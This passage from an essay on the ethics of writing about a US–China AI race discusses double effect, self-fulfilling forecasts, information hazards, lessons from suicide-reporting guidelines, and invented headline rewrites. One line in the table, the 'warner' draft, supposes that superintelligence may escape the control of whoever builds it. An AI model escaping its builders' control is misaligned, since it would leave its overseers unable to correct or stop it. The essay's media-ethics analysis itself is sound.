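Even under the doctrine, foreseeing a harm without intending it is not a complete defence. A doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he only wants to relieve the pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that any plausible version of the doctrine requires people to look for less harmful alternatives. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that they must even accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm, which for the editor might mean accepting fewer clicks.

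Other philosophers reject the doctrine. Some think that only consequences matter, so a foreseen death is as bad as an intended one. T. M. Scanlon argues that a person's intention shows what was wrong with her reasoning but doesn't usually make an otherwise permissible act wrong. Two reporters might publish the same accurate article about Chinese chips, even though one of them owns shares in a weapons company and hopes to start an arms race. It would be strange to say that only that reporter was wrong to publish, since the public has the same reason to read both articles.

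Scanlon seems right about the articles, but we would still think worse of the reporter with the shares. The doctrine's defenders and critics therefore disagree more about which acts are permissible than about whom to blame. They can also agree that a writer who foresees harm should ask whether the story is worth that harm and whether she could tell it more safely.

### Predictions that hide their own mistakes

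King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling predictions are especially troubling because events don't contradict them, so writers lose the usual way of finding out that they were wrong. Their examples come from schools, hospitals and police forces, but much of what they found applies to forecasts of an AI race.

King and Mertens define a self-fulfilling prophecy more broadly than Merton did, because they don't require the prediction to start out false. Their definition also covers cases in which the result would have happened anyway by another route. A careless camper who starts a forest fire has caused it, even if lightning would soon have started a similar one. So a forecaster who helps start a race can't deny causing it on the grounds that China would have raced anyway, though King and Mertens allow that she may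 be less morally responsible in that case.

A prediction can also come true by changing what people count. If software predicts a lot of crime in a district and the police send extra patrols there, they will record more crime even if the residents behave as before. Similarly, an analyst who expects China to race may describe a new data centre as part of the race, when last year he would have called it industrial policy. The forecast would then look more accurate even though China had changed nothing.

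King and Mertens describe a "process mistake", in which people treat something as independent of their work when their work is affecting it. If anyone asks for a justification of the result, the forecaster can say that she was only predicting, and the official who used her forecast can say that he was only preparing for what he expected. Both may be telling the truth, so nobody takes responsibility for what they did together.

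In one of King and Mertens's examples, a software bug makes a police force's crime predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, finds more crime there, and concludes that the software works. Another captain uses the predictions only to share out the difficult patrols more fairly, without changing how many officers go anywhere, and soon notices that the predictions are useless. The first captain can't see that anything is wrong because his own actions made the predictions come true. He is likely to trust the software more next month, which King and Mertens call a credibility feedback loop.

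Someone whose false claim about China helped to start a race would look far-sighted in the same way. The damage would go beyond the race itself, because television producers would invite him back and officials would be quicker to believe his next warning.

None of this makes every self-fulfilling prediction wrong. Doctors sometimes predict that a patient in a coma will not recover, and withdraw life support for that reason. The patient's death makes the prediction come true, but everyone understood that it would, and the doctors may well have been right. King and Mertens mainly want people to notice when a prediction could affect its own result. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025) goes a little further, arguing that such effects give new responsibilities to the people who build, use and regulate predictive systems.

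Forecasters of an AI race can say what they expect China to do if America starts a national AGI project and what they expect if it doesn't. An official who reads only that China will race may think he can do nothing about it. Forecasters can't test their own influence on China by withholding predictions from a control group, because there is only one Chinese government.

### Patel's question

Leopold Aschenbrenner can't say he never thought about his influence on China. In June 2024, on the day "Situational Awareness" came out, Patel pointed out in the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* that people in China would be reading it. He asked why Aschenbrenner had decided it was better to "wake them up to AGI than to stay silent".

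Aschenbrenner said, "I thought about this a bunch." He hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read the essay, but he also had other reasons for publishing it. He thought that "to some extent the cat is out of the bag", because people were already taking AGI very seriously. He might not have published it a year earlier, when fewer people were doing so. He also believed that a government AGI project would need support from both American parties, so a much larger part of society had to take AGI seriously.

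This answer is candid, but its claim that the idea was already out is not very convincing. If the idea was still new enough to alert Americans, it could presumably alert some Chinese officials too. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) calls this an attention hazard. An enemy has many possible weapons to choose from, so learning which ones his rivals fear most helps him choose, even if the facts about all of them are already in print. An essay arguing that superintelligence could defeat any army might help Beijing choose in much the same way.

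Aschenbrenner also had little basis for judging how much harm he might do. A few minutes earlier he had said that he was "really uncertain on how seriously China is taking AGI right now". He found the country so impenetrable that he had little sense of what its elites were thinking. His essay could do a great deal of harm by alerting Beijing if it was not already trying to build AGI, but little if it was.

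Silence had risks too, apart from keeping the public in the dark. As Bostrom points out, clumsy attempts to hide an idea can draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If Americans who worked on AGI had all suddenly stopped talking about it, Chinese intelligence would probably have wondered why.

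Under the doctrine of double effect, alerting China was a side effect, because Aschenbrenner would have preferred that nobody there read what he wrote. But he wanted America to mobilise, and he thought this benefit was worth the risk of alerting China. His answer therefore depends on whether his case for an American project is sound.

A messenger can't use this defence. She says she doesn't want anyone to mobilise, so she can't count American mobilisation as a benefit that outweighs the risk. She needs another benefit, such as telling voters what their government is doing, and it has to come from the particular piece she wrote.

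The exchange also makes it harder to plead ignorance. A local reporter covering a data centre in 2024 could reasonably say she had never considered that Beijing might react to American talk about AI. Someone who writes about the AI race for a living can't reasonably say that now, because Patel asked the question on one of the best-known podcasts about AI. A specialist who has never considered it has been careless, like a driver who doesn't check his mirrors.

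### What editors learned from reporting suicide

Journalists have dealt with harmful true stories before, such as news of a famous person's suicide. The public has an interest in the news, but some vulnerable people may be at greater risk after reading it.

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled earlier studies and found that suicides rose by 13 per cent in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports included the method, deaths by that method rose by 30 per cent. More general reporting about suicide had no clear effect. The studies mostly compared deaths before and after the reports, and there were signs that studies finding no effect were less likely to be published. Even so, this evidence is far better than any we have about the effects of articles on the AI race.

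Health organisations responded with mostly voluntary guidelines on how to report these deaths, and did not ask newspapers to conceal them. The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention advise journalists to leave out the method, avoid sensational headlines, not blame a single cause, and tell readers where to get help.

Media guidelines on reporting suicide seem to change what journalists write. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries and found that reports were about a third more likely to leave out the method after guidelines appeared. Only three of the studies looked at deaths, too few to show whether the guidelines saved lives. Guidelines also tended to work better where journalists had helped write or spread them.

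We can blame a reporter for describing the method in detail, even if everything she wrote is true, because her readers didn't need the detail and she could easily have left it out. We can do so without forbidding her to report the story.

How a story is told could matter in AI reporting too. Bostrom warns of an "evocation hazard", in which a vivid description stirs up feelings that dry prose would not. A countdown clock above an article about Chinese chips might do this. Research on suicide has found that stories of people who came through a crisis can prevent deaths. Similarly, stories about rivals who reached an agreement might make another agreement seem more possible, though nobody has tested this.

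But the comparison with suicide reporting fails in several ways. Researchers studying suicide can count thousands of deaths, whereas only two governments matter most in the AI race, and nobody can count how often they came close to being tempted to race. A writer can also reasonably expect more of an official, who has advisers, intelligence reports and a duty to check what he reads, than of a person in crisis who may be reading alone at night. Finally, suicides after a celebrity's death are thought to involve imitation, but a government that reads about a race may respond by proposing a treaty rather than by racing.

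The most serious difference between reporting on suicide and reporting on an AI race is in what a reporter can leave out. No reader needs to know how a celebrity died, but voters may badly need to know that their government is racing to build superintelligence, and a reporter can't omit that dangerous fact without omitting the news. So the comparison supports careful wording much better than it supports leaving out facts, and it doesn't support a ban on mentioning the AI race. Even with suicide, researchers found no clear harm from general reporting.

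### Four writers and the same half sentence

Imagine that four people read China's Five-Year Plan in March 2026 and notice its half sentence about exploring paths to AGI. Each writes a first draft, and an editor suggests something safer. The drafts and the editor's suggestions are invented.

| Writer | First draft | The editor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | "China joins the race to AGI" | "China's new plan briefly mentions AGI" |
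| Forecaster | "China will be racing to AGI by 2028" | "China will probably race to AGI if America starts a national project, but probably not otherwise" |
| Warner | "Superintelligence will let one country rule the world, so both must stop" | "Superintelligence may escape the control of whoever builds it, so both must stop" |
| Advocate | "China is coming for AGI, and America must get there first" | "America should try to reach AGI first, even though China may not be trying" |

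The reporter doesn't want a race. If she covers AI regularly, she knows that some officials will treat her headline as a reason to race. Thousands of people write about the subject, so her own contribution is probably tiny. But the safer headline is also more accurate and just as short, so she has no good reason to keep the first one. If she keeps it anyway, she is a little to blame, mostly for being careless. She is not to blame if she uses the safer one and an official still panics.

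A writer's reach affects how careful she should be. A news agency's headline may appear in hundreds of papers, so it deserves more thought than a remark on a blog. But a small readership can also matter a good deal, for example if thirty of a newsletter's forty subscribers work for the Senate Armed Services Committee.

The forecaster doesn't want a race either, but she has less excuse for overlooking her influence, since predicting how governments react is her job. The editor's version of her sentence is better only if she believes that China's decision depends on America's. If she thinks China will race whatever happens, it would be dishonest to add an "if" just to calm people down. She should say what she believes and explain why she is so confident.

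The scholar John Mearsheimer is a real example of a forecaster with an unusually sensitive audience. Hanania recalls Mearsheimer saying in class that he sometimes went to China and told people there that they were nice, but that according to his theory, conflict with America was practically inevitable. Hanania found this disturbing, since the surest way to start an arms race is for both sides to think it can't be avoided. Mearsheimer had no duty to hide his theory from the Chinese, but he had a reason to tell them what might prove it wrong, because they could act on it.

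The warner wants to prevent the race, which is to her credit. But her first draft, like many warnings written for humanity's sake, also contains an argument for racing. If she believes that argument and her readers need it, she would be wrong to leave it out, but she should state the danger to the winner alongside it. Otherwise she makes it easier for someone to repeat the argument for racing without mentioning the danger. Transformer reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation.

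The advocate intends America to race and hopes many people will listen. His intention alone doesn't condemn him, because he may be sincere and even right. But he has to count China's likely response as a reason against his advice. The editor's version would require this, because he would have to show that China was racing before using that as his reason. If he refuses the change because the honest version is less frightening, he is much more to blame than if he had overlooked the problem.

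An advocate who will profit from a race should say so, as should many of the people who promote the story, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Officials who later use the story to resist regulation, as Abiri describes, are responsible for that choice, but the writer is still responsible too.

These considerations can't simply be added up, but for writers who don't want a race, wording usually matters most because it is what they can most easily change. A writer with no safer way of saying something important should generally say it. She shares the blame if she could have told the same truth with less risk and didn't take the trouble, or if the story was never worth the risk.

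### Better habits and their drawbacks

The easiest improvement is for writers to say which race they mean. "American companies are racing each other" and "China wants to lead in AI exports" are both more informative than "the AI race is heating up". Lawfare adds that AI knowledge leaks and competitors rapidly copy it, so even a clear leader may not stay ahead for long. Editors will sometimes be right to object that a headline has no room for such distinctions, but the article's opening paragraph does, and "AI rivalry" is hardly longer than "AI race".

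Evidence also needs a date, so that readers can see how old it is. A 2024 claim about Beijing's plans may have been right then but wrong after the new Five-Year Plan. Dates are worth including even though they clutter a story and a government can secretly change its plans the day after publication.

Reporters should include Chinese views, as The Wire China did with those of policy advisers, and explain where they come from. People in China may not be able to speak freely, as Aschenbrenner mentioned when he encouraged Patel to interview Chinese AI researchers. State media may also want to make Beijing look peaceful. A reporter can partly address these problems by using documents as well as interviews and by saying what her sources could risk telling her. Leaving out Chinese views would mean learning about China mostly from Americans, who have their own reasons to exaggerate.

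A story about a race should mention what governments could do instead, such as agreeing to inspections, or tightening security at the laboratories without rushing to build superintelligence. Writing only about a treaty's advantages would amount to campaigning for it. Reporters who worry about that can also cover the reasons people think it would fail, just as they would with a tax bill.

Writers should clearly label their recommendations as recommendations. Lawfare reports that during the campaign for a ban on state AI laws, a technology lobbyist said that America was in a race with China and that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". A reporter who quotes the remark about the race should also say which law the lobbyist wanted. The argument over *AI 2027* showed that labels have limits, and a dishonest writer can use a disclaimer as cover. A label is evidence of what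 a writer meant, but she still has to think about what readers will do.

Finally, writers should correct their mistakes, though this is hard. Fewer people read a correction than the original story, and the correction may remind them of the false claim. If publishing the claim has helped make it true, nobody may notice that it needs correcting. A newspaper could guard against this by saying in advance what would show that a claim was wrong, and checking a year later.
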